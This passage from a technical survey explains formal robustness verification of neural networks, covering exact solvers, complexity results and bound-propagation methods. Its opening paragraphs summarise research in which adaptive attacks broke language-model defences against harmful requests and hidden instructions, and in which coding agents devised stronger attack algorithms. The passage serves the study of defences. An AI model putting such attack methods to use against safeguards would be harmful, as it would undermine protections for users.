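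Defences for language models have repeated the history of image defences. They are meant to stop a model from following harmful requests or instructions hidden in the text it reads. There is usually no agreed ball of permitted changes, so the kind of proof described in the first section cannot be applied, and evaluation rests almost entirely on attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined twelve such defences, most of which had first reported that almost no attacks succeeded, and defeated them with adaptive attacks. One popular benchmark contains only a fixed list of attacks, which developers of new defences soon learn to stop.

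Coding agents have begun to invent attack methods too. In *Claudini*, presented at ICML 2026, researchers gave agents a library of more than thirty published attack algorithms for language models and a fixed computing budget to experiment with. The agents' best algorithms outperformed all the published ones. An attack-based robustness figure for an image classifier or a language model therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks used, and researchers need to measure it again when better attacks appear.

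## 2010 to 2019: exact verifiers and the hardness of the problem

Researchers began trying to prove facts about neural networks before adversarial examples were discovered in image networks. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip, along one axis, from the angles of the arm's six joints. The tip always stayed within 0.35 metres of the centre in the training data, and they wanted to prove that no combination of angles makes the network predict a position outside a given range. Unlike local robustness, this property covers every permitted input, and the output is a number instead of a label, but both kinds of proof must rule out a bad output over a continuous region.

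Their network had three hidden units, each applying the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that is hard to reason about exactly. They enclosed the curve in a row of boxes and used a solver to check whether any output consistent with the boxes leaves the range. If none does, the real network's output must also stay within the range. Otherwise, their tool runs the real network on the input the solver found. If the real output stays within the range, the tool makes the boxes narrower and tries again.

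The tool proved in about six seconds that predictions stay within 0.575 metres of the centre, and it found inputs that break a limit of 0.55. Greater precision took much longer. A check that took 0.13 seconds with boxes 0.5 wide took about 27 hours with boxes 0.005 wide. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) still treats this work as the start of the field.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked with much larger image classifiers. They replaced the continuous neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points, representing manipulations such as scratches or changes of lighting, and searched that set exhaustively, layer by layer. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the method scales to VGG16, a large image network of the time. The search finds any misclassification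 in the finite set, but proving the whole ball safe requires assuming that no misclassifications lie between the points.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption for ReLU networks. It handled networks with 300 hidden units, while earlier tools that reasoned about the whole continuous region had handled at most about 20.

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes linear, and looking for an adversarial example becomes a linear program, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but 300 units have 2^300 on/off patterns, a 91-digit number and far too many to check one by one.

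Reluplex extends a version of the simplex method, the usual way to solve a linear program. This version starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may violate some limits on individual variables. It repairs one violation at a time, adjusting other variables to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when some variable is out of range and no adjustment can bring it back, which proves that no solution exists.

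Reluplex treats the input z and the output h of each ReLU as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It then repairs these disagreements in the same way as violated limits. Take the example network with c = 1.5, and write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the inputs of its two units. An adversarial example is a point in the square with h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. (This counts a tie as a changed label.) One possible run goes as follows:

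| Step | x1, x2 | z1, h1 | z2, h2 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | h1 + h2 is below 1.5 |
| Raise h1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1.5 | 0, 0 | h1 differs from ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1 by raising x1 | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0 | h2 differs from ReLU(z2) |
| Raise h2 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | none |

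At (1, 0.5), class B scores 2 and class A scores 1.5, so the point is an adversarial example. The run did not have to split into separate cases for either unit being on or off.

Repairs alone may repeat without end, so after five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and examines each. This splitting is called "lazy" because it happens only when repairs have failed to settle the unit. Two further techniques reduce the number of cases. As the search proceeds, Reluplex computes tighter limits on each variable, and a unit whose input can no longer be negative (or positive) needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the rest. When a case turns out to be impossible, Reluplex also identifies the earlier split that caused the contradiction and returns directly to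 it.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system then under development for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers had trained 45 small networks to replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLUs in six layers. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

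Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries that each had a solution, with a four-hour limit. Two of the general-purpose solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

They then checked ten safety properties. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four, taking about 110 hours in total. It needed 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. Another property limits the advice a network may give when the vertical separation is large, and Reluplex found a violation after 11 hours. The network's output at that input differed from the lookup table's, and simulations had also revealed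 this discrepancy.

For local robustness they took one network and five arbitrary inputs, and tried five ℓ∞ radii around each. The table gives the verdicts and the times in seconds for four of the inputs:

| Input | Radius 0.025 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust, 609 | not robust, 24 | not robust, 135 |
| 2 | robust, 57 | robust, 285 | robust, 5,880 |
| 3 | robust, 53 | robust, 99 | robust, 863 |
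| 5 | robust, 221 | robust, 1,331 | robust, 14,560 |

The remaining input was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Proofs became much slower as the ball grew, because a larger ball leaves more units that could be either on or off. For input 5, the time rose from 6 seconds at radius 0.01 to four hours at 0.1. Counterexamples were faster to find than proofs, since the search can stop at the first one.

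Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could make its proofs wrong. It checked the accumulated error from time to time, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers and were still among the benchmarks in the 2026 competition. Later tools verify them far faster, and because the networks have only five inputs, researchers have also tested methods on them that enumerate inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks.

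### Why no fast method is known

Reluplex can take exponentially long in the worst case, and so can every other known complete verifier for ReLU networks, because the verification problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

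3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each joining three different variables, any of which may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The following steps turn any such formula, with v variables, into a robustness question about a ReLU network.

1. Give the network one input x_i for each variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Together the inputs fill the cube [0,1]^v, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the midpoint (1/2, …, 1/2).
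2. Give each literal, meaning a variable or its negation, the value x_i if it is plain and 1 − x_i if it is negated. For each clause, add the penalty ReLU(1 − sum of its three literals). When all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one.
3. For each variable, add the penalty x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1). It equals x_i up to 1/2 and 1 − x_i from there on, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.
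4. Let T be the sum of all the penalties. None of them is ever negative, so T is zero only where each of them is zero, which means that every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. T therefore reaches zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Without step 3, the construction would fail. If every variable is set to 1/2, every literal equals 1/2 and every clause sums to 1.5, so all the clause penalties are zero even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

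To get a classifier, let class A have score T and class B a constant score of 1/2. At the midpoint, T is v/2, which is at least 1.5, so the original label is A. If the formula is satisfiable, T is 0 at a satisfying assignment, so the label there is B and that point is an adversarial example.

If the formula is not satisfiable, T is at least 1 at every point in the cube. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Suppose rounding moved that clause's three variables by a total distance of d. At the original point, the clause's literals add up to d, so its clause penalty is at least 1 − d, and the penalties for its three variables add up to exactly d. T is therefore at least 1, so the classifier chooses class A everywhere in the cube and is robust.

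The network is about as large as the formula, and a computer can construct it quickly. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, so finding an adversarial example is NP-hard.

NP-completeness also requires a short proof for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the adversarial example itself as this proof. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) objected that nobody had shown that its coordinates can be written with a reasonable number of digits. They instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the proof. Given the pattern, a linear program can quickly check whether an adversarial example exists. A longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed that whenever an adversarial example exists, there is also one with short coordinates, so an adversarial example can serve as the proof,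 as Katz and colleagues had claimed.

The hardness half of the 2017 proof also contained an error. Instead of step 3, Katz and colleagues required that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) be at most a small number ε, intending to force x close to 0 or 1. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition, including 1/2, where both terms are zero. Katz and colleagues fixed the error in an extended version, and Sälzer and Lange fixed it differently. The simpler penalty in step 3 comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

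Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether a classifier is robust, the opposite question, is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example is a short proof that a classifier is not robust, but a proof of robustness must cover every point and probably cannot always be short. The problem is this hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and also for classifiers that take yes-or-no features and can express arbitrary logical formulas.

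NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Networks built from hard formulas are very different from trained image classifiers, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem becomes polynomial once the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. In practice, a verifier's running time depends on how many units it has to split. Manino and colleagues nevertheless used the construction to create 96 benchmark problems from formulas of 5 to 144 variables, and the verification competition includes a set of such networks.

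### One ReLU as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industry uses such programs for scheduling and logistics, so powerful solvers already existed when researchers began to apply them to neural networks. To use such a solver, a verifier must describe each ReLU with linear inequalities and a variable a that is either 0 or 1.

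Suppose that within the ball the input z of a unit always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues describe its output h by four inequalities:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs with z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then allows only z ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore permit exactly the behaviour of the ReLU. A unit needs no switch if l is zero or more, because it is always on and h = z, or if u is zero or less, because it is always off and h = 0.

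Any valid l and u give the right answer, but loose ones make the solver much slower. The solver starts by letting each switch take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If even this more permissive problem contains no adversarial example, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver tries both cases for a switch, fixing it first at 0 and then at 1. Looser bounds make the first problem more permissive. When z = 0, the true output h is 0, but a switch at one half allows h to be as high as 1 with l = −2 and u = 2, and as high as 10 with l = −20 and u = 20. Errors of this size add up across units and layers, so the solver has to fix many more switches to reach a proof.

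Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

### The example network solved exactly

In the example network x1 and x2 each run from −1 to 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. With l = −2 and u = 2 the encoding is

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2·a1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1)
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ 2·a2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2·(1 − a2)

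and the task is to make h1 + h2 as large as possible. Each setting of the two switches leaves a small linear program:

| a1, a2 | Allowed region | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | x2 ≤ −\|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| 1, 1 | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |

The regions are the four triangles from the previous section, which determined whether PGD succeeded. Together they cover the square, so h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, which proves that the lowest margin is c − 2, as stated in the first section. The network is therefore robust for c = 2.5, and for c = 1.5 the solver returns a point such as (1, 1) as an adversarial example. PGD missed this whenever it started in the left triangle, but the exact method does not depend on a starting point.

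A solver does not have to check all four cases separately. If a1 = 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the total cannot reach c = 2.5 whether the other unit is on or off. This one calculation rules out two cases, and in a network with hundreds of switches such shortcuts can remove almost the whole search.

### Exact answers for MNIST classifiers

Other researchers had already used mixed-integer programs to verify networks. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues was faster mainly because it computed better bounds with less computation. It starts with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each unit, as in the calculation of −2 and 2 above. If these bounds don't show whether a unit's input is positive or negative, the verifier solves linear programs to get tighter ones. It computes all bounds for the ball around the image being verified instead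 of for all possible images, and it keeps separate values for l and u.

They tested how much time each measure saved on a small convolutional network with ε = 0.1, where the full verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. Solving linear programs from the outset raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Computing bounds for all possible images raised it to 58 seconds, and replacing l and u with one symmetric limit raised it to about 4,600 seconds. At finding the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks, the full verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

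The next table compares five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. "Undecided" is the average number of ReLUs that could be on or off within the ball. "Bound-trained" means training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the last network used a different kind of bound from the first two. A range in the accuracy column means the verifier timed out on some images.

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Seconds per image |
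|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, bound-trained | 48,064 | 312 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 46 |
| Small convolutional, bound-trained | 4,804 | 121 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, PGD-trained | 4,804 | 546 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 136 |
| Two hidden layers, PGD-trained | 400 | 55 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, bound-trained | 500 | 298 | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 312 |

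The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier settled nearly every image for a network with 48,064 ReLUs but left a range of 16 points for one with 500. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, yet the PGD-trained one took almost 40 times as long to verify because more of its units were undecided. For the bound-trained one, the verifier settled more than 95 per cent of the images without fixing any switch. The largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, reached the time limit on only 0.31 per cent of images, but it mislabelled 73 per cent of unaltered images.

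The gap between PGD and the exact answer widens with the radius. For bound-trained networks of the small convolutional design, it was 0.3 points at ε = 0.1, 1.1 at 0.2, 3.1 at 0.3 and 9.8 at 0.4. PGD usually succeeded when an adversarial example lay close to the original image and failed far more often when the nearest one was close to the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues noted that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the edge, which would make it look robust under PGD when it is not.

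They also tried to make the hardest network in the table easier to verify by setting the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25 per cent in its second to zero, and rescaling the rest. The share of images on which the verifier ran out of time fell from 16 to 3 per cent, and the proved robust accuracy rose from 69.19 to 81.74 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed and the verifier found slightly more adversarial examples, so the changes probably made the network's existing robustness easier to prove without increasing it.

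## 2018 to 2019: proofs from bounds on the output

An exact verifier finds the lowest margin in the ball, but any positive lower bound on that margin is enough to prove robustness. From 2017 onwards, several groups published fast methods for computing such bounds. These methods are sound but not complete, so a bound of zero or below leaves the answer "unknown".

Bounding methods are fast because they don't split the problem into cases. In the worst case, an exact verifier's work doubles with every ReLU that could be on or off. A bounding method instead replaces each ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler set of input-output pairs that includes every pair the real ReLU can produce and some it cannot. The running time then grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Because the relaxation includes all real behaviour, a margin that stays positive under it also stays positive in the real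 network.

### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit. The exact verifiers of the previous section already used interval arithmetic to find which units were undecided. Interval propagation carries the same arithmetic through to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns these into

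μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends gives the interval of its output. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

On the example network it goes as follows:

1. Each input has centre 0 and radius 1.
2. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they run from −2 to 2.
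3. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 run from 0 to 2, with centre 1 and radius 1.
4. The margin c − h1 − h2 has centre c − 2 and radius 2, so it is at least c − 4.

The true lowest margin is c − 2. No input makes both units equal 2, because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). The bound is too low because intervals don't record which input produced which value, so the calculation includes the case where both units equal 2.

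This kind of error can build up from layer to layer even without any ReLUs. Suppose a network takes two numbers a and b between −1 and 1, computes their sum and difference, then computes the sum and difference of those. The results are 2a and 2b, which lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. After ten rounds of these two steps, the true range is ±1,024 and the interval is ±1,048,576. Negative weights cause this error. If all the weights leading to an output are non-negative, every unit reaches its largest value at the same corner of the ball, and the interval is exact.

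Gowal and colleagues avoid some loss of precision by merging the last layer with the margin, which is the difference between two class scores. Suppose class A scores h + 1 and class B scores h, where h lies between 0 and 2. The separate intervals for the two scores, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, overlap, so they don't prove that A always scores higher. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and leaves a margin of exactly 1.

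### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation also keeps track of how a unit's output depends on its input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and the smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

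The last inequality keeps the output on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Only undecided units need a triangle. The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, so halving both l and u cuts it to a quarter. A mixed-integer solver uses the same triangle when it lets a switch take values between 0 and 1, because the largest output that any of these values permits is the height of the upper line.

In the example network l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

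h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

and the margin is at least c − 3. Here x2 cancels, because the lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. The remaining error comes from the triangles. At (1, 0) they let each unit output 1.5, while the real units output 1.

Replacing each undecided ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the lowest margin into a linear program. Solving it takes polynomial time, but it has a variable for every unit, and a verifier has to solve it again for each image and rival class. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) judged this impractical and looked for a way to bound the program's minimum without a solver.

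### Linear bounds carried backwards

CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, do without a solver by keeping just one line above each ReLU and one line below it. The calculation runs from the output back to the input:

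1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. Neither replacement can raise the sum.
3. The sum now contains the inputs of those units, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute these and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs remain.
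5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the ball with the dual-norm formula from the first section.

In the example both outputs have weight −1, so both upper lines apply:

c − h1 − h2 ≥ c − 2 − (z1 + z2)/2 = c − 2 − x1

The weight vector is (−1, 0), its ℓ1 norm is 1, and the bound over the square is c − 3, the same value the linear program gives.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. For the lower line, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Both methods use whichever slope of 0 or 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if u is smaller. Singh and colleagues considered keeping both lower edges of the triangle but rejected this because the number of constraints could grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers.

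In deeper networks, collecting terms before replacing the next layer preserves the shared dependence on the inputs. The running example in the DeepPoly paper has the same two hidden units as the network here, followed by a second layer with g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and g2 = ReLU(h1 − h2). The score for one class is g1 + g2 + 1. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 7 for this score. For the linear bound, g1 equals h1 + h2 because h1 and h2 are never negative, and g2 is at most (h1 − h2)/2 + 1, so the score is at most 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2. Replacing h1 and h2 with their own linear upper bounds gives x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5. The true maximum is 5.

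The lines require l and u for every undecided unit, and running the same backward calculation from each unit in turn gives tight values. For a network with m layers of n units each, the total time grows as m²n³. On one processor core, CROWN took about a minute per image for networks with more than 10,000 units. It also handles smooth activation functions such as the logistic function, which it bounds with tangents and chords.

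Choosing the lower slope separately for each unit gave a modest but consistent improvement over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169 against one randomly chosen rival class, while Fast-Lin certified 0.00134. Even the larger radius is less than half the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the proofs for this network covered hardly any real change to a photograph.

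Some networks allow far stronger proofs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) report in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that DeepZ, a tool that also uses parallel lines, verified 97 per cent of the images it tried on a network with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, in an average time of 133 seconds. Linear bounds are still in use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines them with the splitting of undecided cases.

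### The dual view

Wong and Kolter derived a closely related bound from linear programming duality. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a second linear program, and any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give a lower bound on the minimum, so neither program has to be solved. Wong and Kolter proved that these constraints have the form of a network very similar to the one that computes gradients, so a single backward pass produces values that satisfy them. In the example, the pass sends a value of 1 back to each hidden unit, multiplies it by u/(u − l) = 1/2, and reaches the inputs as (1, 0). Each unit then lowers the bound by |l|/2 = 1 and the input ball lowers it by another 1, which gives c − 3 again. For each undecided unit, the dual has one free value between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the slope of the lower line. Wong and Kolter fix it at u/(u − l). *A Convex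 Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same pass reproduces CROWN when it uses CROWN's slopes.

For an ordinarily trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's bound certified no test images, although the network still classified 18.32 per cent correctly under PGD attack. The bound certified 94.18 per cent for a small convolutional network that they had trained to make it tight. Tjeng and colleagues found that this network's exact robust accuracy was 95.62 per cent.

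Wong and Kolter also pointed out a use for such bounds after deployment, when the correct label is unknown. If the bound proves that every input within ε of the received one gets the same label, then no input that the network labels differently could have been changed into the received one by a perturbation of size ε or less. A system that flags every input failing this test will catch all adversarial examples within the ball, along with some harmless inputs.

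### What the bounds prove on the example network

The constant c decides which methods succeed:

| c | Interval bound (c − 4) | Linear bound (c − 3) | True lowest margin (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5, robust | 1.5, robust | 2.5, robust |
| 3.5 | −0.5, unknown | 0.5, robust | 1.5, robust |
| 2.5 | −1.5, unknown | −0.5, unknown | 0.5, robust |
| 1.5 | −2.5, unknown | −1.5, unknown | −0.5, not robust |

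At c = 3.5, linear bounds prove robustness, but intervals do not. At c = 2.5, the network is robust but neither method can prove it, so both give the same result as for the fragile network with c = 1.5.

Both methods can prove robustness if the ball is small enough. At radius r, intervals give a margin of c − 4r and linear bounds give c − 3r, while the true margin is c − 2r. For c = 2.5, intervals therefore prove robustness at any radius below 0.625 and linear bounds at any radius below about 0.83, compared with a true limit of 1.25.

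The shape of the ball also affects how tight interval bounds are. In the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −1 to 1, and every combination of their values is possible. Bounding them separately with intervals therefore loses no precision, and both methods give the exact answer, c − 2.

### How loose the bounds are in practice

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, measured the error of bounds on an MNIST network by comparing them with the true minimum margin for ten images. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the size of the true minimum. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the last step, and α-CROWN uses gradients to adjust the slopes of the lower lines.

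| Method | Error at ε = 0.01 | Error at ε = 0.1 | Seconds per image at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0.38 | 9.7 | 0.003 |
| CROWN | 0.07 | 5.8 | 0.002 |
| α-CROWN | 0.07 | 5.0 | 0.11 |

An exact mixed-integer solver took 161 seconds on average at the larger radius, more than 70,000 times as long as CROWN. But when the error in CROWN's bound exceeds the true minimum, the bound is negative even for a robust network, so CROWN would usually return "unknown" at ε = 0.1. The sample was only ten images, but the difference between the radii is too large to be due to chance.

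### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes gave α-CROWN only slightly tighter bounds than CROWN. Salman and colleagues investigated how much such improvements could tighten the bounds. They described a general framework that relaxes each unit separately and covers CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's method. No method in this framework can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every ReLU and the tightest values of l and u that the framework allows. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that even the dual of the original problem, taken before any relaxation, has the same best value.

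To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best bound. They solved two linear programs for every hidden unit, to get its lower and upper limits, and then one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

The next table gives certified accuracy for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. "Exact" is the result from a mixed-integer verifier limited to one hour per image, and a range means the verifier timed out on some images. "Bound-trained" networks were trained to minimise Wong and Kolter's bound.

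| Training | ε | Wong and Kolter | Best triangle bound | Exact | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22–95.82% | 95.83% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% | 84.14% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% | 79.63% |
| Bound-trained | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |
| Bound-trained | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 42.71% |

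For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's bound and the attack are 55 points apart. The best triangle bound narrows that gap by less than 10 points. The exact verifier proved the network robust on at least a further 27 per cent of the test images, so much of the remaining gap comes from the looseness of the triangle relaxation rather than from weakness in the network.

Salman and colleagues also compared bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the distance found by PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the relaxations could certify, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. These ratios somewhat overstate the error of the relaxations, because PGD may miss the nearest adversarial example.

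The bound-trained rows show that the barrier is more serious for some networks than for others. At ε = 0.3 the best triangle bound comes within 0.4 points of the exact value. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that training could produce networks for which the relaxation is accurate. The theorem also does not cover methods that split undecided units into cases or relax several units together.

The barrier applies to the example network with c = 2.5. Its values of l and u are already exact and the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of each ReLU, so choosing better slopes cannot raise the bound above c − 3 = −0.5.

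### Relaxing several units together

The missing information concerns the two units jointly. A ReLU's output is half the sum of its input and the input's absolute value, so

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

The first term is x1. The triangles limit |z1| and |z2| to 2 separately, which allows the second term to reach 2. But |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it cannot exceed 2, and the second term is at most 1. So h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the margin is at least c − 2. This bound is exact. For c = 2.5 it is 0.5, which proves robustness.

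Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, automated this reasoning in a method called k-ReLU, which they too illustrated on these two hidden units. The method takes k ReLUs in the same layer and first bounds the sums and differences of their inputs. In the example, z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 both lie between −2 and 2. The method then divides the permitted inputs into the 2^k on/off cases, in each of which the outputs are linear, and computes the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces. In the example, one of the constraints defining this set is 2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2, the inequality derived above.

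Their tool, kPoly, uses this relaxation to refine DeepPoly's bounds. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units and ε = 0.015, they measured the volume of the box that encloses all possible outputs. It was 4.5 × 10^14 with each ReLU relaxed separately, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The volumes exaggerate the improvement because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. The typical width of a side, taken as the tenth root of the volume, fell from about 29 to 5.9 and then to 3.5. Most of the gain came from using pairs, which matters because the number of cases doubles with every unit added to a group. For larger groups, the tool combines the relaxations of smaller subsets.

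*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating one ReLU at a time. It relaxes the ReLU's output as a function of each of the unit's inputs, instead of only their weighted sum z. In the example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. In the same way, h2 is at most 1 − x2. The two limits add up to 2, so this relaxation also gives the exact margin.

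### What relaxations can express

The tightness of a bound depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Interval arithmetic doubled the range of 2a when the network computed it through a sum and a difference, but it is exact for a network that multiplies a by 2. Rewriting a network can therefore tighten its bounds, but for some functions no rewriting makes a single-neuron relaxation exact. In *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this for the maximum of several numbers. They also proved that a ReLU network can compute the maximum in a form that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly.

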